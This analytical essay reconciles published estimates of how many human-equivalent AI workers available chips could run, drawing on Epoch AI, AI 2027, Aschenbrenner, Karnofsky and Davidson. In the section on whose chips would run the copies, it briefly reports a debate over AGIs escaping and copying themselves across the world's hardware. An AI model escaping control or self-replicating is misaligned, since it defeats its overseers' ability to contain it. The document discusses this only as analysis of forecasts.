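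Epoch's chip-based total is measured in forward passes. METR published one token total for each run, without separating tokens read from tokens written, and Epoch treated them all as written. If METR's total covered only the tokens GPT-5 wrote, and its tasks resembled these small ones, each worker would need about five times as many forward passes as Epoch assumed, and the count would fall from 7 million workers to 1.3 million. If the total included every cached token, each worker would need a twelfth as many forward passes as Epoch assumed, and the count would rise to 84 million.

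Longer jobs have a similar ratio of input to output tokens. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed quotes figures for agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, where an eight-hour run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by the output alone gives 38 million workers, while dividing by input and output combined gives 640,000. The agents didn't necessarily achieve as much in eight hours as a person would have.

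None of these studies measured how many tokens a discovery takes. METR tried to estimate how much human work improvements took in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, interviews with two of the most active contributors and an AI model's estimates both suggested about 16 hours of human work per 1% gain in speed, and most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. A conversion based on software tasks with known solutions could easily overstate how much of this kind of work AI could do.

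### How hard the chips can work

Epoch based its 5% to 30% utilisation partly on estimates for two openly available models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. In May 2026 it modelled in more detail how chips run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model that scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch's index of capabilities. A model can process all the tokens in a request at once, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads. Memory usually limits how fast it writes, as in Dean's calculation.

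Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated speed when arithmetic was the limit and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth when memory was. Neither percentage can be used as the utilisation figure in the equation, because a working chip is limited sometimes by arithmetic and sometimes by memory. Overall utilisation depends on how much text the language model processes for each answer.

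The table covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million chips of the two types Epoch modelled, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The first two columns are Epoch's, and the rest are calculated from its inputs. The utilisation figures leave out the arithmetic for looking back over earlier text.

| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second, all these Blackwell chips | Utilisation | Output tokens per day on 480,000 H100-equivalents | Eight-hour workers at 2.7 million tokens a day |
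|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 27% | 104 trillion | 38 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 24% | 31 trillion | 11 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 10% | 2.6 trillion | 1 million |

All three utilisation figures fall within Epoch's original range, and none is close to the 86% that Dean's copies would need in early 2027. Epoch's 19 trillion tokens fall between the table's figures for the two longer kinds of request.

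The count changes 40-fold with the length of the request, even with the same chips, model and human token rate. ChatGPT messages are mostly short, but an agent doing a day's work on a large codebase is closer to the bottom row. OpenAI couldn't move its chips from chat to long jobs and keep producing 19 trillion tokens a day.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for real agents, because Epoch assumed that the model processes every request without a cache. But Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion parameters per token, fewer than Epoch's lowest guess for GPT-5, and many of OpenAI's chips in 2025 were older than Blackwell. Both differences would lower the figures in the last two columns.

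### The same count on newer chips

OpenAI has since disclosed how much electrical power its datacentres use, which gives a firmer basis for estimating the size of its fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from these disclosures that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate through 2025, it passed 1.1 million in early September, so the October estimate was about right.

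Reports suggest that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and research. Half of its 1.74 million chips is 870,000, which would run 12.7 million eight-hour workers, or 4.2 million human-equivalents, at the same number of workers per chip. Uncertainty about the size of the fleet puts the count between 9 and 16 million workers, less than a twofold range. Epoch's original interval spans a factor of 750, so knowing exactly how many chips OpenAI has would hardly narrow the count.

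The fleet also excludes the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that these would add about 25%.

Only projections exist for the end of 2026. Outside analysts expected OpenAI to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts, and Epoch thought this would mean another fourfold increase in computing power, to about 7 million H100-equivalents. If half of that computing power still served users, it could run about 51 million eight-hour workers with GPT-5.

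Newer chips may also be better at running agents than you would expect from their FLOP/s. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power at 8-bit precision had grown 2.6-fold. The agent figure uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If OpenAI's chips improved in the same way, the 51 million would become about 90 million. But in Epoch's model from May, capacity for both short and long requests grew about 3.4-fold a year, almost the same rate as computing power, so the size of this gain depends on how one models the chips.

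OpenAI's customers won't all be using GPT-5, though. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost $30 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-5. If the price rose because the model takes three times as much computing power, the 90 million falls back to 30 million. Scarcity could explain some of the increase instead. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, and chip rents had risen by about 30% in 2026. A newer model may also need fewer tokens for the same task, or finish tasks that GPT-5 would have failed.

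The count covers only the tasks these models can do. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capabilities index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How AI 2027's hardware forecast has held up

These fleet estimates can also test Dean's chip forecast. The 2026 entries in the right-hand column are projections that assume OpenAI's fleet grows three- to fourfold during the year and the world's stock grows 2.6-fold.

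| H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company, average over 2025 | 1 million | 0.9 to 1.1 million (OpenAI) |
| World, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 10% to 15% |
| Leading company, average over 2026 | 4 million | 3.2 to 4.4 million |
| World, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 52 million sold |

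Dean's estimate for 2025 was very accurate. The two columns define an H100-equivalent slightly differently. Dean multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, while Epoch uses its speed at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the choice rarely matters, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed. The number of chips running is less certain than the number sold. Epoch's figure of 16 million assumes that buyers take three months to install them. If they take six, only about 12 million were running.

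Dean's estimates for 2026 seem to have been about right for the leading company and too low for the world. He expected the leading company to draw about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. OpenAI may not have had the most chips, since Epoch's median estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 was 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with an interval reaching 2.5 million. Whichever company led, it had at least roughly as many chips as Dean expected.

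The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, reached a similar verdict in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found computing power mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run, where it guessed that no company had done one much larger than GPT-4.5's, released in February 2025. Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, with capabilities rather than computing power behind schedule.

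This supports only one of the inputs behind the 200,000 and 300,000 copies. Those figures also depend on thousands of specialised chips in early 2027, a model about the size Dean guessed and a 6% share for research copies. Dean expected that share to be 4% in 2026. It may be rising quickly, since Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

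### Other counts of the same kind

Milkweed also used METR's tasks but worked from prices. AI models did 13 hours of human work for about $80, or roughly $6 an hour. Milkweed took that to be half the cost of renting an H100 for an hour, so each H100 could do the work of two people. At that rate, Nvidia's installed stock of about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people. Epoch's figures imply nearly five people per chip.

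The agreement is weaker than it looks because both counts rely on METR's tasks and Milkweed's assumes that a chip rents for about $12 an hour. At the $2 that Latent Space reported, $6 would rent three chips for an hour, and Milkweed's estimate would fall from 8 million to 1.3 million. The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 1.3 million, because the price of the tokens includes the AI companies' profit. Milkweed also counts only Nvidia's chips in the world's supply, leaving out Google's and Amazon's.

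A later count, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, estimates 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. It assumes that 3.6 million chips are available to run models, that eight of them together produce 1,500 tokens a second after allowing for idle time, and that each worker writes 100 tokens a second. Leading agents run at that speed, so the result is in effect the number of copies that could run at once. The speed is also close to the 94 tokens a second behind Epoch's count, so the two results are easy to compare. Epoch's count was 2.3 million human-equivalents at OpenAI alone, several months earlier.

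Several of its inputs look wrong. It starts from a world stock of 6 million H200s, but companies had already sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed. It also leaves out the cost of reading input because of caching, but Bai and colleagues found that input tokens made up most of an agent's cost even with a cache. The low stock makes the count too small and leaving out reading makes it too large, so 6.8 million could be roughly right only by luck. The same piece gets about 8 million from the industry's revenue and 15 million from its electricity supply, but those estimates also assume workers who write 100 tokens a second. Epoch's October count is older but better to quote, because Epoch published its code and an interval wide enough to reflect how little anyone knows about tokens per task.

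## Judging the steps that take a count into the billions

Epoch AI's count for OpenAI came to a few million workers. To get from millions to billions, an author has to assume more chips, cheaper or faster copies, or several more years of growth. Karnofsky expects his first AIs to earn the money for more hardware. Aschenbrenner expects his researchers to become 100 times as fast as people. Davidson imagines a year when the world has vastly more computing power than it does now. Stewart Hunter and Taylor scale up a count for GPT-4 to match the training runs of the 2030s.

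### How many chips a billion workers need

On Davidson's figures, GPT-4 needs about 10^13 FLOP/s to match one person at ten tokens a second. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s at the same rate. A billion human-equivalents would therefore take 10 million to 200 million H100-equivalents running at full rated speed. If the growth in Epoch AI's estimates continues, companies will have bought about 52 million by the end of 2026.

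| FLOP/s for one human-equivalent | Where the figure comes from | H100-equivalents for a billion, at full speed | At 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | GPT-4, Davidson | 10 million | 50 million |
| 5 × 10^13 | GPT-5, Epoch AI | 50 million | 250 million |
| 10^14 | Karnofsky | 100 million | 500 million |
| 2 × 10^14 | Dean's model for early 2027 | 200 million | 1 billion |
| 10^15 | The human brain | 1 billion | 5 billion |
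| 10^16 | Cotra's transformative model | 10 billion | 50 billion |

Epoch AI's count gives much the same answer without a separate guess about utilisation. In that count, 480,000 H100-equivalents run 2.3 million human-equivalents of GPT-5, so a billion would need about 206 million H100-equivalents, four times the world's stock of AI chips. If that stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, by around the middle of 2028 it could plausibly run a billion human-equivalents of GPT-5, if it did nothing else. OpenAI alone would need about 30 times the fleet it expects to have at the end of 2026. A trillion would take a thousand times as many chips in every row.

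### Buying more chips

Karnofsky gives two reasons in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* for expecting "billions or more". AIs that do skilled work can earn money to buy or rent hardware, and they can find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. He gives no date or growth rate for either.

The size of this step depends on his first count. If the training run lasted a year, he starts with 317 million copies and needs only about three times as many to pass a billion. With Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, he starts with 3.2 million and needs about 300 times as many.

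Money probably wouldn't limit Karnofsky's count. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Its main text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, calculates that computing power equal to a human brain costs about $10 an hour, assuming that an A100 rents for $1 an hour and delivers 10^14 FLOP/s in practice. At that price, one of Karnofsky's copies would cost $1 an hour, and almost any job would pay enough to cover another copy. If a copy needed as much computing power as Cotra estimates, it would cost $100 an hour, and only very well-paid work would cover it.

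Chips are harder to get than money. Davidson pointed out that nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips at the time, when Nvidia's data-centre business brought in about $10 billion a year. He concluded that chip supply would be the main limit on how many AIs anyone could run. A rich developer can expand quickly by renting chips that other companies already own, but one that starts with 10% to 15% of the world's chips can expand only seven- to tenfold that way. To grow further, it has to wait for factories to make more chips.

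Karnofsky's threefold step could therefore take months. The 300-fold step would require a tenfold increase from renting and then about three and a half years of growth in the world's stock of computing power, unless each copy also came to need less computing power.

### Making each copy cheaper

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates how fast both of Karnofsky's routes could go. Computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together they would let the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year. The paper suggests a starting population of perhaps 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. How long they take to become a billion, which it doesn't calculate, depends on which growth rate continues:

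| Growth per year | What it assumes | Years from 100,000 to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | More hardware, no gain in efficiency | 10 |
| 5x | The paper's conservative scenario | 5.7 |
| 12x | Its moderate scenario for the coming decade | 3.7 |
| 25x | Current trends continue | 2.9 |

The tenfold fall in cost is based on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. Like Aschenbrenner's price argument, this tracks the price of an ability that models already had. A company could have used the saving to run 500 times as many copies of GPT-3.5, but it would more likely have switched to a stronger model that cost more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges this choice and argues that smarter researchers are often worth more than extra ones. That may well be right about research, but then the number of copies would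 grow more slowly than 25-fold.

Electricity may also limit the growth in hardware. The paper assumes that computing power for running models could grow 10,000-fold in a decade. That would turn the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 into 200 billion. If each used as much power as an H100-equivalent in the Memphis datacentre that Anthropic rents, together they would draw about 270,000 gigawatts. Amodei expected the whole industry to build 300 gigawatts in 2029. Chips will become more efficient, but they would have to improve enormously to close that gap.

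Software might make up for slower hardware. The paper estimates a roughly even chance that AIs improving their own algorithms would make progress accelerate without any extra chips. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work objected that growth can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between finding an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. If a company needs a month to retrain and test each new model, its AI population can't double every day, however many researchers it has.

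### Aschenbrenner's 10 billion

Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed, or 10 billion human-equivalents, would write about 17 billion tokens a second at the rate he assumed for a human. The chips he assumed could do that if the model were small enough. Half of his 30 million A100-equivalents, at 30% utilisation, could produce about 22 billion tokens a second from a model the size of Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion parameters per token. Each copy would write 167 tokens a second, not much faster than leading agents in 2026, which write about 100.

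The hardware for the 10 billion estimate is possible, but the estimate also requires a small model to do an AI researcher's job and a person's thinking to take very few tokens. With Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model, the same chips would run about 42 million human-equivalents. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 needs 94 tokens a second to match one person, so 17 billion tokens a second would do the work of about 180 million people.

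### Davidson's 3 trillion

The largest figure comes from a passage of Davidson's report that Stewart Hunter and Taylor quote. Davidson supposes that AGI takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP/s to run. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Training uses a tenth of the computation available in that year, so the total is 10^37 FLOP.
2. Another tenth, 10^36 FLOP, runs AGIs that do research on AI software.
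3. Dividing 10^36 FLOP by 10^16 FLOP/s gives 10^20 seconds, or about 3.2 trillion years of work.

Because all of this computation takes place within one year, 3.2 trillion copy-years also means 3.2 trillion copies running at once.

Davidson measures the 10^37 FLOP of training in what he calls 2020-FLOP, the computation a developer would need with the algorithms of 2020. Performing 10^37 FLOP of physical computation in a year would take 317 trillion H100-equivalents, about six million times the stock at the end of 2026. Better algorithms since 2020 would supply part of that increase, and chips would supply the rest.

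His main model assumes that running one AGI takes 10^17 FLOP/s, also with 2020 algorithms, which would cut the count to about 320 billion. But he then counts each AGI as 60 human researchers, multiplying by three for working without sleep or leisure, two for better motivation, and ten for speed. He gives speed extra weight because he expects one mind working for 1,000 years to achieve more than 1,000 minds working for a year each.

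Stewart Hunter and Taylor take 3 trillion as the top of Davidson's range and the 30 million copies of his imagined GPT-6 as the bottom. But the 30 million would run on one company's training chips, and the 3 trillion on a tenth of all the computation available in a much later year. Davidson gave the 3 trillion figure to show that developers would probably build AGI before they had that much computing power, not to predict that the first AGIs would number in the trillions. If developers could run trillions of copies of a fully trained system, they could have started earlier with a less thoroughly trained one and let it think much longer about each task.

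In a footnote, Davidson draws the opposite conclusion about the first count, that the AI workforce would at first be smaller than the human one because the earliest AGIs would need so much computation for each task.

Suppose a developer trains AGI with a thousandth of the computation but needs 1,000 times as much to run each copy. The reviewer's own model of this tradeoff allows training computation to be cut by up to about that factor. Training then takes 10^33 FLOP, and if it still uses a tenth of the year's total, another 10^33 FLOP is left for research. Each copy needs 10^19 FLOP/s, so only 3.2 million can run. The count falls by a factor of a million because the developer has a thousandth of the computing power and each copy needs a thousand times as much.

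Davidson's model usually reaches 10 billion AGIs within two years of training the first one, partly because AIs speed up research on chips and software, and partly because he assumes that training takes 10^36 FLOP. Anyone who can perform that much computation is already close to being able to run a billion copies. He notes that this isn't true if AGI turns out to be easier to train.

### How *Counting AGIs* gets both 8,000 and 6 billion

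Stewart Hunter and Taylor varied their assumptions. They started from a projection, based on Epoch AI's work, that the largest possible training run in 2030 will use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. They assumed the run lasts 100 days, which implies a compute pool of 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. They tried several human token rates, from 1.16 tokens a second (typing speed) to 13.33 (Davidson's ten words a second).

| Method | Main assumption | Human-equivalents in 2030 |
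|---|---|---|
| Rising cost | FLOP per token rises in proportion to training computation | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| Flat cost | FLOP per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion, at 13.33 tokens a second |
| Human brain | Each AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Chips | 102 million H100-equivalents run a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20 million to 225 million |
| Chips, with better use of memory | The same chips produce 3.3 times as many tokens | 65 million to 750 million |

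At the same human token rate, the flat-cost method gives nearly 800,000 times as many AGIs as the rising-cost method. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that FLOP per token grows as training computation raised to a power a. If the length of the run stays the same, then:

Growth in the count = (growth in training computation)^(1 − a)

The 2030 training run is about 9,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Stewart Hunter and Taylor estimate that OpenAI's traffic equaled about 675,000 copies of GPT-4 at Davidson's rate. If a = 1, the larger model uses up all the new hardware and the count stays at 675,000. If a = 0, all the new hardware runs extra copies and the count reaches 6.1 billion. With a = ½, as in the Chinchilla scaling law, it reaches 64 million.

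The rising-cost method gives even less than 675,000 because it starts from GPT-3, which learned from only about 300 billion tokens. If the ratio of training computation to FLOP per token never changes, the amount of training text never changes either. The 2030 model would then have about 110 quadrillion parameters and learn from no more text than GPT-3 did. No developer would build such a model, and Stewart Hunter and Taylor call this their least appealing method. With GPT-4's ratio they get between 52,000 and 5.9 million, depending on the human token rate and on whether all of the model's parameters are active. (They print that ratio a hundred times too low, but their counts are correct.)

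The flat-cost method has the opposite problem, because it implies a model that seems too small for its training budget. Running 6.1 billion human-equivalents on that compute pool would limit the model to about 135 billion active parameters. Using the whole training budget on a model that small would take about 235 quadrillion tokens, more than 20,000 times Davidson's estimate for GPT-4. Developers might use some of the computation to let the model learn from its own attempts at problems, so a small model is possible, but it's hard to see why they would train it so much without making it larger.

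Stewart Hunter and Taylor argue for flat costs by citing an Epoch AI finding that companies do best when they divide computing power about equally between training and running models. If companies also divide their researchers equally, they argue, efficiency should improve at the same rate for both. But equal effort doesn't guarantee equal results, because one kind of improvement may be easier to find.

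Applying the Chinchilla law directly to the 2030 training run gives about 41 trillion parameters and, at Davidson's rate, 21 million human-equivalents. The brain method gives 22 million and the chip method 20 million. The chip result is close partly because that method also assumes that model size grows with the square root of training computation, but the brain estimate is independent. Tens of millions therefore seems a better central estimate than 6 billion for the hardware behind a single training run in 2030.

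Stewart Hunter and Taylor also reach the billions by averaging. The mean of all their counts, across all years and methods, is 2.8 billion. Without the ten highest and ten lowest counts, it is 61 million. They multiply each mean by three because AIs don't sleep, by four to allow for several AGI projects, and by two in case training stops. This gives 67 billion from the full mean and 1.5 billion from the trimmed one.

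Neither average is a forecast, because both mix different years and the flat-cost counts for the 2030s dominate the first. Two of the multipliers also change what is being counted. The factor of three converts human-equivalents into eight-hour workers, and the factor of four adds other developers' chips. Only the factor of two gives the same developer more copies. Applying it alone raises 61 million human-equivalents to 122 million, while applying all the multipliers gives 1.5 billion.

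### If human-level work takes many more tokens

All these counts are based on the assumption that a token from an AI is worth as much as a token of human thought. Stewart Hunter and Taylor's last method drops this assumption. Their formula divides by ability per token where it should multiply, but the correction in their table goes in the right direction. If a model needs 10,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the flat-cost count falls from 6.1 billion to 610,800 and the brain-based count falls to 2,200.

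Readers disagreed about how long such a penalty would last. One expected the first transformative AI to need every available trick and a huge amount of computation, perhaps with millions of copies working together effectively as one AGI. Another agreed about the first system but thought it would make itself efficient within hours or days.

That seems optimistic. The AI would have to find large savings, and some of them would probably require training a new model, which takes months. But 10,000-fold looks too pessimistic for work that AI can already do. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work. That is about 2 to 21 times as many as a person would think in an hour at Davidson's rate of 13.33 tokens a second. With that penalty, the flat-cost method gives between 290 million and 2.9 billion human-equivalents, and the Chinchilla-sized model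 gives between 1 million and 10 million. Nobody has measured the penalty for work that no AI can yet do, such as running a research programme for a year.

### Whose chips would run the copies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Stewart Hunter and Taylor had chosen the wrong compute pool. They counted copies on the developer's own hardware, but he expected AGIs to be running on most of the world's chips soon after somebody built the first one. The AGIs might escape and copy themselves, somebody might leak or steal the model, or other companies might build their own. Even if none of that happened, the developer could earn so much from each rented chip that it would outbid every other customer. If two companies had AGI and bid against each other, the chips would run AGIs whichever company won.

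Stewart Hunter and Taylor replied that the period before this happened might be substantial, because AI progress could stall at about human level, for example if development reached a plateau, governments imposed a pause, or a war over Taiwan stopped chip production. Byrnes answered that these events would mostly delay better models, and that people could still run the existing model on existing chips. A war would also give rival countries more reason to steal that model.

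They accepted much of this but maintained three objections. A barely general AI would be less likely to escape than a superintelligent one. Only a few companies would be close enough to catch up, so rivals would multiply the count only modestly. And long-term contracts would tie up many of the chips that the developer wanted to rent. Another reader added that customers would need time to start buying AGI's services, so the developer couldn't immediately outbid everyone.

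Byrnes has the better argument about where the chips end up. A cloud company would have no reason to refuse the highest bidder just because AI progress had stalled. Stewart Hunter and Taylor are right that the change would take time, and their pool is the relevant one for estimating how many AI researchers a company would have in the first few months. Byrnes's pool is better for estimating the number of AGIs in the world a year or two later.

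Counting the whole world's chips instead of the leading company's fleet changes the count less than the cost per token does. If the company still has 10% to 15% of the world's chips, the switch raises the count seven- to tenfold. If the training run used only half of the company's chips, the increase is 14- to 20-fold, which would take 22 million human-equivalents to between 300 and 440 million.

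Byrnes would divide all the world's computing power, including home computers, by 10^14 FLOP/s, his preferred estimate for the brain. By that estimate, the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 would run about 520 million human-equivalents at full rated speed, or about 100 million at 20% utilisation. He doesn't expect AGI to be a language model, so its utilisation may differ from that of today's models.

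## Converting the figures to one unit and finding which inputs separate them

Byrnes disagreed with Stewart Hunter and Taylor about a single input, the hardware. Most pairs of published counts differ in several inputs at once, and some of the differences cancel, so the headline numbers don't show where two authors disagree. To find out, a reader can convert the counts to one unit in three steps:

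1. Find the token throughput. If the author gives copies, multiply them by the tokens per second that each one writes. If the author gives human-equivalents, multiply by the author's own human token rate. If the figure is a total amount of work, first divide it by the length of the training run.
2. Divide every throughput by the same human token rate to get human-equivalents.
3. Take two estimates and swap in one author's inputs for the other's, one at a time, noting how much the count changes.

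The equation for human-equivalents uses only multiplication and division, so the effects of changing each input multiply to give the whole gap between estimates, regardless of the order of the changes. None of the papers includes the conversions in this section.

The table uses three human token rates: 1.67 tokens a second (100 a minute) from Aschenbrenner, 10 from Davidson, and 94 implied by Epoch AI's count.

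| Estimate and year it refers to | Published figure | Tokens per second | Human-equivalents at 1.67 | At 10 | At 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 300,000 copies | 3 million | 1.8 million | 300,000 | 32,000 |
| Steinhardt, 2030 | 1.8 million years of work | 13 million | 7.6 million | 1.3 million | 135,000 |
| Amodei, about 2027 | Millions of instances | 33 to 300 million | 20 to 180 million | 3.3 to 30 million | 350,000 to 3.2 million |
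| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 copies | 69 million | 41 million | 6.9 million | 730,000 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | 100 million human-equivalents | 139 million | 83 million | 14 million | 1.5 million |
| AI 2027, September 2027 | 300,000 copies | 200 million | 120 million | 20 million | 2.1 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 7 million eight-hour workers | 220 million | 132 million | 22 million | 2.3 million |
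| *Counting AGIs*, chip method, 2030 | 20 to 225 million | 261 million | 157 million | 26 million | 2.8 million |
| Karnofsky, about 2036 | Several hundred million copy-years | None | 317 million | 317 million | 317 million |

Two rows need extra assumptions. Amodei's range is based on one to nine million copies, each assumed to write at the 33 tokens a second he observed in 2024. Karnofsky's count is based on a training run assumed to have lasted a year. His count is the same in every column because he took the compute needed to run each copy from estimates of the brain's computing power and didn't use tokens.

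The published figures for 2027 range from 300,000 to 100 million. When converted to workers running at 10 tokens a second, they all fall between about 3 million and 30 million.

Epoch AI's row looks out of place because OpenAI's chips in 2025 could already produce more tokens per second than the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in the scenario's September 2027. GPT-5 is a much smaller model than the ones Dean imagined, so each token takes far less computation. Converting the figures to tokens per second compares how much output each author expects from the hardware, but not how good that output would be. GPT-5's tokens and Agent-4's count equally, though they surely aren't equally useful.

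### How fast a person thinks, and for how many hours

The human token rate scales every token-based row by the same factor, so it can't change their order. Switching between Aschenbrenner's rate and Epoch AI's changes those rows 56-fold. The rate also affects how they compare with Karnofsky's count, which is 2.4 times Epoch AI's at the slowest rate in the table and 136 times at the fastest.

Estimates of the rate differ partly because they measure different activities. *Counting AGIs* includes typing, at 52 words a minute or 1.16 tokens a second, and reading, at 238 words a minute or 5.3 tokens a second. Aschenbrenner's figure for internal monologue comes to 75 words a minute, less than a third of reading speed. It's hard to believe that people think so much more slowly than they read. He also allows for the extra tokens a better model uses, which should have made his rate higher.

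Steinhardt puts condensed inner speech at 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens a second. His rate for thoughts expanded into full sentences is about 93 tokens a second, almost the same as Epoch AI's 94. The match is a coincidence, because his rate is for people and Epoch AI's is for a particular model on particular work.

For work that AI can already do, a rate measured on real tasks is better evidence than introspection, but no such rate exists for the work these forecasts describe. Ten tokens a second is at least close to 12.5, the geometric mean of 1.67 and 94, so it's a reasonable rate for comparing forecasts.

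Working hours matter less, but they are easy to miss. Three of Epoch AI's eight-hour workers equal one human-equivalent running continuously, but only if they work every day, including weekends. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a continuous worker equals about 4.4 full-time employees, and Epoch AI's 7 million workers equal about 10 million.

Aschenbrenner's 100 million would work as many hours as 440 million full-time researchers. Karnofsky's 317 million copies would work as many hours as 1.4 billion full-time employees if they ran all year.

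### From 300,000 copies to 100 million researchers

Aschenbrenner's 100 million is 333 times the 300,000 copies in Dean's forecast for early 2027. The gap comes from four changes:

1. **Speed, a factor of 23.** Dean's copies each write 230 tokens a second. If a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, the 300,000 copies are 6.9 million human-equivalents.
2. **Human token rate, a factor of 6.** At Aschenbrenner's 1.67 tokens a second, the same output counts as 41 million human-equivalents.
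3. **Token throughput, a factor of 2.** Dean's copies produce 69 million tokens a second. Half of Aschenbrenner's chips produce 139 million, which raises the count to 83 million.
4. **Rounding, a factor of 1.2.** Aschenbrenner rounds 167 million up to 200 million before he halves it, so 83 million becomes 100 million.

Speed and the human token rate together account for a factor of 138, though neither increases the number of chips or tokens. How that factor splits between them depends on the common rate. At the scenario's own rate of 13.3 tokens a second, the two factors would be 17 and 8 instead of 23 and 6, but their product would be the same.

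AI 2027 itself also gives the number 300,000, for September 2027. Aschenbrenner's headline figure is still 333 times as large, but the inputs contribute to the gap in different proportions. The copies in AI 2027 run at about 50 times human speed, or 667 tokens a second. Speed then accounts for a factor of 67, the human token rate for 6 and rounding for 1.2. The throughput factor falls to 0.7, because Aschenbrenner's researchers would together produce fewer tokens than the scenario's copies.

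At one human token rate, Aschenbrenner's 14 million human-equivalents are only twice Dean's 6.9 million. But the two authors reach similar totals with very different amounts of hardware:

| Input for 2027 | Aschenbrenner | Dean | Aschenbrenner's figure divided by Dean's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute pool, in H100-equivalents | 9.4 million | 7 million | 1.3 |
| Share given to workers | 50% | 6% | 9 |
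| Tokens per second from each H100-equivalent | 30 | 172 | 0.17 |
| Token throughput | 139 million | 69 million | 2 |

Aschenbrenner allocates nearly 12 times as much hardware to AI workers as Dean does, but expects about a sixth as many tokens from each chip. He bases his estimate of tokens per chip on the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Dean's is higher because it assumes specialised chips that run close to their arithmetic limit.

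If OpenBrain gave half of its computing power to its research copies, it would have about 60 million human-equivalents, more than four times Aschenbrenner's number. If its chips also ran at only 30% of their peak speed, it would have 21 million, and the two forecasts would roughly agree again. So the near-agreement depends on which corrections a reader makes. It's fair to say that both forecasts give a leading company enough chips to run several million to several tens of millions of human-equivalents in 2027. Their agreement within a factor of two depends too much on luck to support anything more precise.

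Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers on OpenAI's real hardware is 23 times Dean's 300,000 copies, though the two use similar numbers of chips (480,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, respectively). Epoch AI's eight-hour workdays account for a factor of 3, and OpenAI's higher throughput accounts for a factor of 3.2. The remaining factor of 2.4 arises because Dean counts copies that write 230 tokens a second, while Epoch AI counts workers who need 94.

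### From GPT-4 to Karnofsky's first human-level AI

Karnofsky's 317 million copies are about 1,060 times Davidson's 300,000, and only two inputs separate them:

1. **Compute pool, a factor of about 10,600.** Davidson's chips perform 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s and Karnofsky's perform 3.2 × 10^22. At Davidson's running cost, Karnofsky's pool would run 3.2 billion human-equivalents.
2. **Running cost, a factor of 10 the other way.** Davidson needs 10^13 FLOP/s for each human-equivalent and Karnofsky needs 10^14, which brings the count down to 317 million.

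Changing one input at a time can describe situations that would never occur. For example, a developer with 10,000 times OpenAI's 2022 hardware wouldn't train another GPT-4. Extending Davidson's method to the amount of training compute Karnofsky assumes gives about 17 million human-equivalents, 58 times Davidson's count for GPT-4. Karnofsky's figure is a further 18 times higher because he bases the compute needed to run a human-level AI on the brain, which gives a lower requirement. The factor of 58 shows the effect of the passage of time, and the factor of 18 reflects a disagreement about how efficient human-level AI will be.

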